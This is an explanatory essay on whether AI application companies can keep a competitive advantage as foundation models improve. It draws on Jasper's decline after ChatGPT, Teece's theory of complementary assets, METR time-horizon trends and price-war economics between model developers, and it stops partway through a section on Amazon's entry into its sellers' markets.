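# Can AI application companies defend their products against model upgrades?

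## What AI application companies sell and what makes a position defensible

An AI application company sells software that relies on a foundation model, a large AI model that can serve many different products. It usually buys access to the model from a model developer, a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google that trains foundation models. Harvey sells such software to law firms, Cursor to programmers and Jasper to marketers. Their rivals can buy access to the same models, and model developers keep releasing better ones. A new model may do by itself what customers were paying the application company for. Investors and founders, most of whom have a financial stake in the answer, disagree about whether such a company can hold a lasting advantage.

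### One request through a contract reviewer

Suppose an application company sells a product that reviews contracts. A customer's in-house lawyer uploads a twenty-page supply agreement and asks which clauses depart from the customer's standard terms. The lawyer sees only the application: a login, an upload box and, a minute later, a list of flagged clauses. The customer pays the application company, say, $100 a month per user.

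Users don't see the harness, the software around a model that supplies context, calls tools, keeps state and checks results. Here the harness turns the file into text and fetches the standard terms from wherever the company stores its contracts. It sends both to the model with instructions, then checks that every clause the model quotes appears in the agreement. It also saves the result so that later questions can build on it. The customer's subscription covers all of this.

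The contract store is a system of record, software that holds an organisation's authoritative data. *The New Moats*, an essay by the investor Chen (2017), lists three main kinds in a business: records of customers, employees and assets. The vendor of such a system charges the customer its own fee, whether or not anyone adds AI on top.

The application company then pays the model's developer for each token, a short piece of text that is often a word or part of one. The bill for running the model on users' requests is called the inference cost. Suppose the agreement, the standard terms and the instructions come to 20,000 tokens, and the harness sends them five times, once for each type of clause, for a total of 100,000 input tokens. *AI Models Are the New Rebar* (Dubach, 2026) gives March 2026 prices per million input tokens of $3.00 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and $0.10 for Qwen 3.5-35B,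 a Chinese open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run). The review would cost 30 cents with Claude or one cent with Qwen, plus a charge for the text that the model writes. For a lawyer who reviews forty agreements a month, input charges would take $12 or 40 cents out of the $100.

The developer in turn runs the model in data centres, some rented from cloud companies, whose owners buy chips from companies such as Nvidia. In Excess Returns' *Full Transcript*, the analyst Azeem Azhar divides the industry into the same layers: chips, hosting, foundation models and applications. His scheme has no separate layer for the harness, which usually belongs to the application company, though model developers build harnesses too. Narayanan and Kapur's *Up the Stack* places ChatGPT and Claude Code one layer above the models they use.

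Real prices show a similar gap between what the customer pays and what the model developer receives. In *Chris Lu, co-founder of Copy.ai, on the future of generative AI*, the interviewer, Asplund, gave figures of $16 paid to OpenAI for 100,000 words and about $99 charged to Copy.ai's users. Lu did not dispute them, but said that staff cost the company more than OpenAI did. How much of that gap an application company keeps as gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs such as inference, depends heavily on the model developer's prices.

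If the lawyer's employer rented the model itself to save the difference, it would have to build its own harness. Tunguz, an investor in software companies, argued in June 2026 that the harness is the hard part. Someone has to design the loop in which the model works, test the results continually and retune everything when the model changes. Most companies will not staff a team to do that for every piece of software they use, so a few vendors do it and spread the cost over many customers. This is a good reason for applications to exist, but it does not determine which vendor gets the business or at what price.

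### What "wrapper" means

Programmers have long used "wrapper" for code that encloses other code and passes requests through to it. The word became an insult after OpenAI let outside companies build on GPT-3, its 2020 language model. Copy.ai, which wrote marketing copy, was an early target. Lu told Asplund that people asked whether the product was just a wrapper around GPT-3, and that at the beginning it was, since the founders had launched it in two weeks.

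The worry behind the word "wrapper" dates back to at least January 2021, when TechTalks' *What does it take to create a GPT-3 product?* (2021) listed a business model that competitors can't copy among the things a GPT-3 company would still need. The newsletter Latent Space (2024) recalled that by 2023 people "constantly derided" GPT wrapper companies and asked where the moat was. In March 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google & Accel's Atoms 2026 Cohort* (2026), investors at a start-up programme with some 4,000 applicants described nearly 70% of the rejected entries as simple wrappers with little innovation. Used this way, the word is a judgement of the start-up and gives little information about how its product works.

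The term "wrapper" covers a range of products. A thin wrapper adds little beyond an interface and prompts to someone else's model. The software vendor Command AI's *How to differentiate a thin GPT wrapper from a THICK GPT wrapper* (2023) gave the example of an AI writing assistant that a team builds on a free Saturday. A thin contract reviewer would be an upload box and a paragraph of instructions. Adding the customer's standard terms and the check on quoted clauses would make it harder to reproduce. Companies with thicker wrappers may also have their own models. Copy.ai recorded which outputs its users copied or saved, used those records to train existing models further (fine-tuning), and ran 20 or 30 such models by the time of the interview.

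Harvey and Cursor both add a lot of software around the underlying model. Harvey built isolated computing environments, links to law firms' own systems, and workspaces that keep each client matter separate, according to the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession. The investment firm CRV says Cursor's makers rebuilt Visual Studio Code, an existing code editor, so that the model has the customer's whole codebase as context.

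A thick product takes longer to copy, but competitors may still copy it. Thin products are not unique to AI either. The investor Gil points out in *Defensibility & Competition* that a few people build most new software products in a few months, so a few other people can clone them in about the same time. Some very large companies started with products like these and became defensible later. On this view, "it's just a wrapper" accurately describes many young companies but is a poor predictor of whether they will become defensible.

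### A benefit and a barrier

These defences are usually called moats, after Warren Buffett's picture of a good business as a castle with a moat around it. The strategy writer Hamilton Helmer uses a more exact concept, "power", which he defines as "the set of conditions creating the potential for persistent differential returns", as quoted by Commoncog. In other words, a firm with power can keep earning more than its rivals. Diaz's *7 Powers Hamilton Helmer* summarises the conditions as a benefit and a barrier. The benefit is an advantage that brings in more cash, through a higher price or a lower cost, and the barrier is whatever stops rivals from copying that advantage. A contract reviewer that catches more bad clauses than its competitors has a benefit, but it has no barrier if they can catch as many by switching to the same model.

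Fast growth meets neither condition by itself. Sacra's *Jasper* estimates that Jasper, which like Copy.ai sold AI-written marketing copy, reached $42.5 million in annual recurring revenue within twelve months of launch. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. According to Sacra's *AI writing goes enterprise*, individuals and small businesses then dropped their $50-a-month subscriptions to Jasper and Copy.ai for ChatGPT, which was free or cost $20 a month, and the two companies' revenue went flat or fell. Their earlier growth showed that people wanted the product, but such demand also attracts competitors.

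A head start is a temporary advantage. The blog A Smart Bear argues that being first helps only when others cannot easily follow. Its example is Snapchat, which invented "Stories", posts that vanish after a day, before Facebook and Instagram copied the idea. Gil reckons that a successful start-up usually has four to seven years before its main competition shifts from other start-ups to large incumbents, but he saw Microsoft, Notion and others move much faster in generative AI.

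Creating value is different from capturing it. If the contract reviewer saves the lawyer two hours, worth $200 to the employer, it creates $200 of value, and the seller captures whatever part of that it keeps as profit. A lone seller might charge $100. If ten sellers offer the same review, each has a reason to undercut the others until the price is close to the cost of serving one more request, and the customer keeps nearly all of the gain. Economists call this the Bertrand paradox.

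Narayanan and Kapur apply it to the model developers, whose products they consider close substitutes. Their historical cases include the fibre-optic boom of the late 1990s, when network capacity grew 186,000-fold in seven years, prices crashed and about $2 trillion of stock-market value disappeared, while much of the benefit went to the businesses that used the networks. This history is open to dispute, and they report that their colleague Mihir Kshirsagar attributes the thin profits of railways, electricity and telecoms mainly to regulation. They also expect companies that sell finished products to keep more of the value than companies that sell model access, because products differ more and customers find them harder to leave. Application companies already sell finished products, but the same advantages give model developers a strong reason to sell them too.

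### Who profits from an invention that others can copy

The standard theory of value capture comes from the economist Teece (1986), who asked in *Profiting From Technological Innovation* why firms that invent something so often earn little from it while imitators and customers do well. Teece argued that when imitation is easy, the profit may go to the owners of certain complementary assets, the things a firm needs besides the invention to make money from it, such as factories, sales forces and repair networks.

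The main case in Teece's *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a later version of the paper, is the CAT scanner. EMI, a British electronics and record company, developed the scanner and brought it to the United States in 1973. It was more sophisticated than hospitals' usual equipment, so buyers needed training and servicing that EMI was badly placed to provide. Competitors could take the scanner apart and copy its essential features. General Electric, which already sold medical equipment to hospitals and had a reputation for servicing it well, began taking orders for its own scanner in 1976. By 1978 EMI had lost its lead to Technicare, another medical supplier, and GE soon passed both. In 1979, theSAME year EMI's engineer Godfrey Hounsfield shared the Nobel Prize for the invention, the collapse of the scanner business forced EMI into a rescue by another company. EMI's failure was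 partly bad luck, because new federal rules had shrunk the market in 1977, but those rules applied to GE as well.

Only some complementary assets give their owner this kind of leverage. Teece separates generic assets, which any firm can buy and use for many purposes, from specialised ones, which involve dependence between the asset and the invention. Ordinary factory equipment can make running shoes, so owning it gives a firm no hold over a shoe designer. Mazda's rotary engine and the specialised repair shops that serviced it, however, depended on each other. Specialised assets are slow and risky to build, so a firm that lacks them when imitators arrive may not have time to catch up.

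A start-up that works out a clever way to review contracts could end up like EMI, which invented the CT scanner but lost the market to GE. This would happen if a vendor of contract storage software copied the method and offered it to its existing customers. But the start-up could also be in GE's position, because the hard invention was the model, which other companies developed. At least three developers sell models of similar quality, and a company that has lawyers' trust and their past contracts might earn more from the invention than the developers do. Teece also warns that an innovator that depends on another firm for a key asset may find that it has trained a better-placed competitor. An application company's model supplier can become such a competitor.

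In Teece's account, complementary assets matter most after an industry has settled on a dominant design. Before that, firms compete mainly over the design itself. Nobody yet knows whether lawyers will end up using a chat window, a word processor add-in or an agent that works unattended overnight, so owning complementary assets may matter less now than it will later. Teece also doesn't list which assets are scarce in a given industry. Finding out requires evidence, for each asset, of whether a rival lacks it and whether the rival could get it in time.

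Founders and investors most often say that four things can make a position defensible. Proprietary data is information that rivals cannot readily buy or collect, such as a record of the clauses agreed in thousands of past negotiations. Workflow integration means building products into a customer's approvals, compliance checks and reporting until "ripping them out becomes painful", in the words of an opinion piece in Fortune (2026). Permissions are the rights to read a customer's records, act in its systems and do work that the law reserves for approved parties. Distribution is an existing route to buyers, through a sales force, a default setting or a bundle with software they already pay for.

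## How a better model removes the reason to buy an application

Founders count on those four assets to prevent absorption, the loss of an application's advantage when a new model, or a product from the model's developer, does the same job. Absorption begins with what Holovetskyi's *The Wrapper Problem Is Worse Than You Think* describes as a gap between what a model can do and what an ordinary person can get it to do. In 2021, for instance, GPT-3 could write a decent Facebook advertisement, but mostly for people who knew how to phrase the request.

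An application company makes up for what a model can't yet do well on its own. It may write and test the prompts itself, add retrieval (software that finds relevant documents and gives them to the model), or connect the model to tools such as a calculator. Customers pay for this, so everyone, including the model's developer, can see roughly how much it is worth to them. Then the next model handles poorly written prompts, or the developer adds the missing feature to its standard chat window. When the subscription comes up for renewal, customers compare its price with what they can already do without the application. Some cancel and others ask for a discount, even if the application works as well as when they bought it.

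Prompts are especially vulnerable to model upgrades, because a model that correctly guesses what the user wants doesn't need elaborate instructions. Holovetskyi expects knowledge of a trade, such as how lawyers actually review contracts, to remain an advantage for longer, but still for months rather than years, since a model developer can hire lawyers too.

Leonis Newsletter's *Zero or Hero*, written by an investor in AI start-ups, predicts which features model developers will absorb first, based on how many industries want a feature and how hard it is to build. Basic text generation and summarising are easy to build and almost everyone wants them, so developers absorb them quickly. A simple tool for one industry can survive for a while because few people have noticed it, but it may lose that protection as it grows. Difficult products for a single specialised field are the safest. The scheme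 is plausible, but its author has invested in specialised healthcare companies of the kind it ranks as safest.

### Better models and bundled features

A model developer can close the gap with an application by improving the model or by adding software around it. Products that let people upload a picture and ask questions about it lost their novelty when OpenAI's models themselves gained the ability to take images as input, according to Holovetskyi. File reading, web search and memory of earlier conversations usually come instead from software that the developer builds around the model and includes in a subscription people already have.

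Developers generally sell a more capable model to application companies as well, so a company that sells contract-review software can switch to it and improve its product. A new ChatGPT feature, however, improves only ChatGPT. Existing subscribers get it at no extra cost, so it can draw customers away from a separate product that does the job somewhat better.

Many releases combine the two. In March 2025 OpenAI added much better image generation to ChatGPT, and users made more than 700 million images in the first week. Leonis Newsletter says this left Midjourney, which specialises in image generation, struggling to stay relevant. But the 700 million images show interest in a new feature, and many of the people who made them may never have considered paying for an image generator. To show absorption, we would need to know how many Midjourney subscribers cancelled.

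Connections to other software can lose their value too. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol is a common standard for linking models to outside data and tools. Leonis Newsletter argues that before the protocol existed, a start-up could build a business on providing those links.

### Why the same upgrade can help one product and hurt another

A simple model makes the effect of an upgrade easier to see. Suppose a customer already has the best general product, such as ChatGPT or Claude, and is deciding whether to buy an application as well. The application's extra value is

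number of tasks × value of a completed task × (application's success rate − general product's success rate).

This is the most the customer should pay for it. The figures below are invented and cover 100 tasks worth $4 each. The first product writes marketing copy, and the second answers questions from a customer's delivery records, which the general product can't access.

| | Application | General product | Lead | Extra value |
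|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copywriting, before the upgrade | 85% | 60% | 25 points | $100 |
| Copywriting, after | 88% | 80% | 8 points | $32 |
| Delivery records, before | 60% | 10% | 50 points | $200 |
| Delivery records, after | 85% | 12% | 73 points | $292 |

Both applications got better, but the copywriting product lost about two-thirds of its value. Its prompts and templates had made up for a skill the old model lacked, and the new model has that skill without them. At 85%, the product also had little room to improve, and many of its remaining failures might come from vague briefs, which a better model can't do much about.

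The records product gained $92 from the same upgrade. The general product still fails at nearly everything because greater intelligence doesn't give it facts such as which supplier delivered late in March. The application already had the records, and the upgraded AI misreads them less often. In economists' terms, the upgrade is a substitute for the copywriting product's prompts and a complement to the other product's records. In this model, an upgrade raises an application's value whenever it adds more points to the application's success rate than to the general product's.

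A bundled feature is worse for the copywriter than a better model. If OpenAI raised ChatGPT's rate to 80% with a feature that the application company couldn't buy, the application would stay at 85% and its lead would shrink to five points, worth $20.

The records product is less safe than the table suggests, because the general product's 12% rate holds only while it has no access to the delivery records. *Build Where AI Labs Can't Follow* (Beliūnas, 2026) lists connectors to popular business software among the things that model developers now ship. Suppose the customer connects the delivery records to Claude and the general product's rate rises to 75%. The application's lead shrinks to ten points and its extra value to $40. The $292 therefore depends on who controls access to the records.

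The formula also counts a failed task as worth nothing, when a bad contract clause can cost far more than a good one earns. If each failure costs $20, a product must succeed more than 83% of the time to be worth using. With the copywriting percentages applied to legal drafting, the application earns the customer $40 per 100 tasks before the upgrade, while the general product would lose money. After the upgrade, the application earns $112, while the general product, at 80%, would still lose $80. The application becomes almost three times as valuable even though its lead shrinks from 25 points to eight. Once the general product also passes 83%, the size of the lead matters again. The cost of failure may help explain why lawyers and doctors keep paying for specialised products that are only a little better.

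Investors may lower a company's valuation before any of this happens. Leonis Newsletter suggests multiplying the usual valuation by one minus the chance that a foundation model will make the product obsolete. If that chance were 90%, a company normally valued at $100 million, or ten times its recurring revenue, would be valued at $10 million. Nobody can measure that chance, so the result depends mostly on the investor's opinion.

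### Jasper

Jasper is the usual example of absorption. Contrary Research dates its first product to January 2021, when the company was called Conversion.ai and sold templates for Facebook and Google advertisements. On 17 October 2022 its co-founder announced a $125 million investment, led by Insight Partners, at a valuation of $1.5 billion (Rogenmoser (2022), *Jasper Announces $125M Series A Funding Round, Bringing Total Valuation to $1.5B*). Sacra puts Jasper's annual recurring revenue at $72 million, up 70%, by November, the month ChatGPT came out.

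Within a year Jasper had cut its internal valuation by 20%, according to former employees cited in McKay's *Jasper Appoints New CEO and Cuts Internal Valuation as AI Growth Slows*. That would make the company worth about $1.2 billion. The newsletter *The Best New AI Products* reported that Jasper had forecast $90 million in recurring revenue for 2023, then lowered the forecast by at least 30%. The new forecast would be $63 million at most, less than Sacra's estimate for the month of ChatGPT's release. Jasper also laid off staff, and in September 2023 both founders stepped down as chief executive and chief technology officer.

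By then Jasper was changing its product. In a LinkedIn post quoted in EMARKETER's *What should marketers know about Jasper?*, Rogenmoser wrote that the company had moved from "a writing assistant" to an AI copilot for marketing teams. It bought Clipdrop, an image tool, in 2024. *Jasper AI Platform Delivers 342% ROI Per Forrester* (Blake, 2026) reports that Jasper launched an agent in June 2026 that monitors how brands appear in answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and that in October it expanded a program that places its own engineers inside customers' marketing teams. So Jasper now sells a monitoring service that exists because people use ChatGPT. The company was still in business on 3 December 2026, when it described itself as "an applied AI company for enterprise marketing" (Jasper, 2026).

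It is unclear whether Jasper's revenue has recovered. SQ Magazine gives $120 million for 2023 and $35 million for 2024, and reports a 53% fall, although those figures imply 71%. Everything-PR gives $55 million for 2024. GetLatka, a database of software companies, lists $120 million for 2023 and $88 million for 2025. The $120 million figure is hard to reconcile with the lowered forecast. Built In's *Jasper Company Growth, Stability & Outlook* cites the company's own report that enterprise revenue doubled in a year, with more than 850 enterprise customers. That suggests the new strategy attracted customers, but the increase could be small if enterprise revenue started low.

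The timing of the decline is consistent with ChatGPT having caused it. So is the pattern of losses, since a cheap chatbot was the closest substitute for the individuals and small businesses that left. They seem to have left mainly because anyone could now get similar writing by typing an ordinary request, for little or no money, rather than because of a leap in capability. Sacra's *ChatGPT commoditized AI copy tools* describes ChatGPT's writing as similar in quality to what Jasper and Copy.ai sold, and Jasper was already buying its models from OpenAI.

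Jasper had other problems that would have hurt it even without ChatGPT. Sacra's *Platform AI Squeezes Jasper* points to start-ups that rented the same models, and to the writing features that appeared inside Notion, Microsoft Word and Google Docs. According to Sacra's *Jasper's Reliance on Paid Acquisition*, the company had also depended on paid marketing from the start. A company that finds its customers through advertising needs them to stay long enough to cover its cost. If many of Jasper's customers were already leaving after a few months, the business may have been weak before ChatGPT launched in November 2022. Cancellation rates from before then would help to settle this.

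The best comparison is Jenni AI, which also sold a writing tool to individuals and competed with the free ChatGPT. Sacra says Jenni held up by concentrating on academic writing, where students wanted citations and a way to import their sources. ChatGPT often invented citations at the time, so Jenni was still ahead on them, and students would pay for accurate citations even though they no longer had a reason to pay for general writing quality. This fits the simple model well, but Sacra's account draws on an interview with Jenni's chief executive, who has an interest in presenting it this way.

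### Data analysis as a built-in feature

Unlike Jasper, which lost customers to a whole new product, start-ups that sold AI data analysis had to compete with a single added feature. Language models are unreliable at arithmetic when they produce an answer word by word, but they can write code that does the arithmetic correctly. The start-ups built a harness to run that code. A user uploaded a spreadsheet and asked, say, which region's sales had fallen. The model wrote a short program, the harness ran it, and the user got a chart. In 2023 OpenAI added the same process to ChatGPT and called it Code Interpreter.

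Holovetskyi writes that an entire category of data-analysis wrappers "became redundant overnight", but names no company and gives no revenue or customer figures. Beliūnas similarly claims that "chat with your docs" tools, which answer questions about an uploaded document, lose their advantage with new model releases. It is plausible that people stopped paying for simple upload tools, but less plausible that this happened overnight, because a company with confidential files, or with a database too large to upload, had reasons to keep its existing tool. If a competent programmer could build such a product in a few days, clones would have driven the price down even if OpenAI had done nothing.

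Some failures that look like absorption have simpler causes. Leonis Newsletter uses 11x, which sold AI sales representatives, as an example of what happens when general models catch up. But the newsletter also reports that 70–80% of the companies that tried the product left after a three-month trial, and one client, ZoomInfo, found that it did worse than human sales staff. Customers would probably have left even if models had stopped improving.

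### Sam Altman's advice

In April 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on the podcast 20VC that a start-up could either assume that models would stay as they were and build around their weaknesses, or assume that they would keep improving quickly. He thought too many had chosen the first strategy, and said OpenAI would "steamroll" them by doing its job. He said this was "not because we don't like you, but because we have a mission", as quoted in The Decoder's *Sam Altman explains why OpenAI might steamroll your AI startup*. The podcast's summary, 20VC (2024), records his view that 95% of start-ups should bet on continued rapid improvement.

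Lightcap's test is whether a company would be pleased if the model became 100 times better. A company that keeps asking for early access to the next model is probably on the right track. But Lightcap also said that most companies could explain clearly how better models would help them, so most would pass the test, and it can't identify the few that will last. Lightcap's employer, OpenAI, sells models to these companies and benefits if they all want the newest one.

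The first half of the advice is sound, since a company that spends a year working around a model's clumsiness ends up in the position of the copywriting product in the table. The second half is weaker, because a product can gain from an upgrade and still lose its lead. Even the copywriting product improved from 85% to 88%. Beliūnas nearly contradicts Altman by warning that OpenAI and Anthropic will absorb every product that gets better when their models do. Yet the same article praises Harvey and others for getting stronger with each release. The two statements can be reconciled if "better" in the warning refers to a higher success rate and "stronger" in the praise refers to a larger lead.

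Rival applications also limit what an application can charge. Cohen (2024), in *AI startups require new strategies*, argues that established companies usually ignore a new technology long enough for start-ups to get ahead, but that this time they have not. They have the same models as the start-ups, and they already have the customers. Suppose two products can both read the delivery records. One completes 60% of tasks and the other 55%, so the better one can charge $20 more per 100 tasks. An upgrade lifts them to 85% and 80%. Each product is now worth $100 more to the customer per 100 tasks, but the better one can still charge only $20 more than its rival.

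Altman's advice can therefore keep a company from building something that the next model will make pointless. But competitors can follow the same advice, so in Helmer's terms it provides a benefit but no barrier.

### How fast the models improve

How long a lead lasts depends partly on how quickly general models improve. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives recent figures from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR's main measure is a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In November 2026 METR found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models reached up to 27 hours on hard tasks with checkable answers, mostly in software.

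At that pace the time horizon grows about tenfold in a year, so by the time a customer renews a one-year contract for an application, general models could handle tasks ten times as long as they did at signing. The trend looks solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated METR's analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The horizons themselves were less certain, and could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

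A tenfold longer horizon doesn't imply any particular success rate on a customer's tasks. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to thirty is therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. Success also varies among tasks of similar length. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and was inconsistent on the rest. An application that handled only the tasks GPT-5 always completed would have had nothing left to sell, but it could have kept its whole lead if it handled only those GPT-5 always failed.

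METR's tasks are also self-contained. The model gets everything it needs at the start, as a new contractor would, and a computer can usually mark the result. Much of what customers buy applications for depends instead on their own records and on somebody's judgement of whether the work is good. Epoch AI also finds that progress has sped up, but warns that it may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to verify. METR's November update included some tasks of this kind. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR still rated the newer models "borderline above the bar", whereas models from a year earlier had been "clearly below" it.

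Internal figures from OpenAI and Google show a much larger gap between benchmarks and ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the time horizons the two companies measured on their own employees' tasks with estimates for the same models on METR's scale. At an 80% success rate, the METR-style estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam had to extrapolate those estimates from another index of model capability, so the multiples are rough, but even a much smaller gap would leave plenty of room for a good harness to improve results.

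A model with a short horizon can still replace an application that does short tasks. In November 2022, models were far from the one-hour horizon they reached by March 2025, but ChatGPT still took Jasper's customers because Jasper wrote advertisements, which are only a few sentences long.

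## Why model developers enter their customers' markets

Jasper lost customers to OpenAI, which supplied its models and then offered ChatGPT to the same people. A developer that competes with its customers may lose their business, so it needs a good reason to do so. In a July 2026 essay, Narayanan and Kapur argue that developers have one, because selling access to models won't stay profitable.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have similar costs and sell models that perform about equally well, which customers can check on hundreds of public benchmarks. Customers can switch easily because routing software can send the same request to any of the three. Developers can also change prices at any time and sell everywhere, whereas some railways had local monopolies. Narayanan and Kapur expect competition under these conditions to push the price of inference towards its marginal cost, the cost of processing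 one more request.

### A price war between two developers

This is the Bertrand paradox again, and two sellers are enough to produce it. Suppose developers A and B offer identical models and each spends $2 to process a million tokens. Customers want 1,000 million tokens a month and will pay up to $10 per million.

If both charge $10, each sells half and earns $4,000 above its running costs. If A cuts its price to $9.90, it sells all 1,000 million tokens and earns $7,900, while B earns nothing. B can then win back every customer by charging $9.80, and the two keep undercutting each other until the price reaches $2. They stop there because a company that charged less would lose money on every sale, and one that charged more would lose all its customers to the other.

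At $2, neither developer has anything left to pay for training its model. Selling more doesn't solve the problem. Narayanan and Kapur assume that the industry earns a net margin of 5%, which is higher than airlines usually earn, and must recover $4–8 trillion of investment in five years. It would then need revenue of $16–32 trillion a year, and the upper figure is about a quarter of the world's GDP. This calculation assumes thin margins, so it depends on the argument that margins will be thin.

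Small changes to the example restore profits. If A's model were worth $3 more per million tokens to customers, A could charge just under $5, keep the whole market and earn almost $3,000. If switching away from A cost customers the equivalent of $1 per million tokens, A could charge them nearly $3.

### Scarce computing and a lasting lead

The research firm SemiAnalysis expects a shortage of computing capacity to keep model margins high, Narayanan and Kapur report. Suppose A and B can each process only 600 million tokens a month. If A undercuts B, B can still sell 400 million tokens at $10 per million to the customers A can't serve, for a profit of $3,200. B won't match a price below about $7.33, because it would then earn less even if it sold 600 million tokens. The price therefore stays well above $2. Once each developer has enough computers to serve the whole market, the price falls back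 to $2.

Narayanan and Kapur think the shortage is temporary. *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (Peterson, 2026) gives some figures that support them. Anthropic reportedly has at least $518 billion of infrastructure obligations over about a decade, roughly 80% of which it can't cancel or reduce by using less. A developer that must pay for its computers anyway has a strong reason to sell all their capacity, even at low prices. But demand is growing too, so even a temporary shortage could easily outlast many start-ups. Firms that already had ChatGPT's business subscription in June 2025 were generating about four times as much text with it by March 2026.

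A lasting lead in capability would also protect margins, and one developer might gain such a lead by using its AI to speed up its own research. Narayanan and Kapur call this highly implausible and point out that it would have no historical precedent. Their guess is reasonable given the past, but OpenAI has made an automated AI researcher a business goal, and Anthropic takes seriously the prospect of AI systems that develop their successors. If one developer did gain such a lead, application companies might be worse off than in a price war, since the leader could charge them more for a model they couldn't replace.

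### Where developers look for profit

Business software companies have avoided this trap for decades, with gross margins of 75% or more. Narayanan and Kapur give three reasons: an extra copy costs almost nothing, the product stays useful for years, and customers find it hard to leave. They expect model developers to seek the same advantages by selling products and services. OpenAI has long earned most of its revenue from ChatGPT. In early 2026, Anthropic still earned most of its revenue from its API, which lets other companies' software use its models, but its coding product, Claude Code, was growing fast.

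Developers now also sell help with installing AI. According to Peterson, OpenAI announced in May 2026 that it would own most of a separate business, the OpenAI Deployment Company. In October Anthropic committed $100 million to train 10,000 engineers who build systems alongside customers. Narayanan and Kapur also point to Claude Tag, an AI "digital worker" that Anthropic launched in June 2026. A company that puts such a worker on every team may find it very hard to replace, because it picks up knowledge that nobody has written down.

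Developers' valuations add to the pressure. Peterson calculated the revenue OpenAI and Anthropic would need to justify their spring 2026 valuations of $852 billion and $965 billion. If investors require a 15% annual return and the companies eventually keep 25% of revenue as free cash, the two would need a combined $2.79 trillion a year within ten years. With a 10% return and a 40% cash margin, they would need $733 billion. Neither margin looks possible for a company selling a commodity near cost.

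Services alone wouldn't make up the shortfall. Accenture, one of the world's largest consulting firms, generated $10.9 billion of free cash flow in its 2025 financial year, about 3% of what OpenAI and Anthropic would each need in Peterson's more demanding case. To earn enough from anything other than model access, a developer would have to enter very large markets or a great many smaller ones.

### What holds developers back

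Many specialist markets are too small to interest a model developer. Anthropic's annualised revenue was above $47 billion in May 2026, so a product that earned $50 million a year would add about 0.1%. The engineers who built it could probably earn the company more by working on Claude Code.

Specialists also need things that a general supplier may not want to provide. According to Peterson, the robot maker Figure chose to develop its own AI because it needed models designed for robots, and OpenAI's aims were broader. Narayanan and Kapur add that model developers lack the teams that software vendors spent decades placing with customers, while vendors such as Microsoft already have the sales channels.

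However, a small market protects application companies much less when a model developer can enter it cheaply. The developer may need only a set of instructions and some connections to other software, rather than a new product with its own sales force. Anthropic released 11 plugins of this kind in one day in January 2026.

The risk of losing customers is a stronger restraint, but it depends on how much profit those customers bring in. Suppose an application company pays a developer $20 million a year for inference, and the developer could earn $5 million by launching a competing product. If the developer keeps half of the $20 million as profit, it would be foolish to risk $10 million for $5 million. If price competition has cut its margin to 5%, it has only $1 million to lose. Price competition therefore pushes developers towards new markets and also gives them less reason to protect their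 existing customers.

Intel usually avoided competing with firms that built devices around its processors, according to earlier field research described in *Competing with Complementors* (Zhu and Liu, 2018). Those firms had to invest heavily in products that worked only with Intel's technology, and they would have invested less if they had expected Intel to copy them.

Application companies can threaten to leave more easily than Intel's partners could, because they can switch models. But if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell competing products, leaving one of them means buying from another competitor or using an open-weight model. Narayanan and Kapur report that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert predicts leading developers will let their API businesses decay to protect more profitable products. The fear of losing API customers would then hardly deter developers from competing with them.

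### When it pays to own the application

An application owned by a model developer avoids the fee for using that developer's model, but is usually tied to it. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses this trade-off with a two-period mathematical model. In the first period, an application company can buy only from an established developer. In the second, a rival offers an equally capable model at a low fee, and the company can stay or switch.

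Switching has a cost, because experience with the first model makes it cheaper to adapt that model again. But the established developer has also published technical information, which makes the rival's model easier to adapt. The application company chooses its effort one period at a time, and this effort determines the quality of its product:

first-period quality = (1 + openness) × (revenue per use − model fee) ÷ (2 × adaptation cost).

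In one of the researchers' illustrations (openness 1.5, revenue 5, fee 2.5 and adaptation cost 1), an independent company achieves a quality of about 3.1. Merging with the developer removes the fee, which makes more effort worthwhile and doubles quality to 6.25.

The second period can reverse the result. If experience has no value, the independent company switches to the cheap rival, benefits from both developers' published information and reaches a quality of about 14. The merged company must keep its own model, and its quality stays at 6.25. Over both periods, the merged company earns 31, while the separate developer and application company together earn 43.

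Experience changes this by making it less costly to adapt the first model again. The cost is divided by 1 + *k* × first-period use, where *k* measures how much the company learns. With the same values, the merger becomes more profitable than separation when *k* exceeds about 0.12, and users are better off with the merger when *k* exceeds about 0.17. When learning is weak, a merged company would lose less if it were allowed to use the rival's model for some of its work.

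Xu and colleagues assume a single application company, so the developer in their analysis has no other customers who might leave. They also study a merger, whereas a developer that launches its own legal product competes with companies it supplies. Their trade-off still applies to such a product. A contract-review tool owned by Anthropic would avoid the model fee, but an independent one could switch to whichever model worked best on contracts.

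### What happened on Amazon and in app stores

Economists have studied similar conflicts on older platforms under the name "platform-owner entry". Zhu and Liu collected data on 163,853 products that only outside sellers offered on Amazon in June 2013. Ten months later, Amazon itself was selling 4,852 of them, or 3%. It tended to choose products with higher prices, better sales and better reviews. It tended to avoid products that needed more work from the seller, measured by how many customer questions sellers answered. Each extra question answered per month was associated with about 10% lower odds of Amazon entering.

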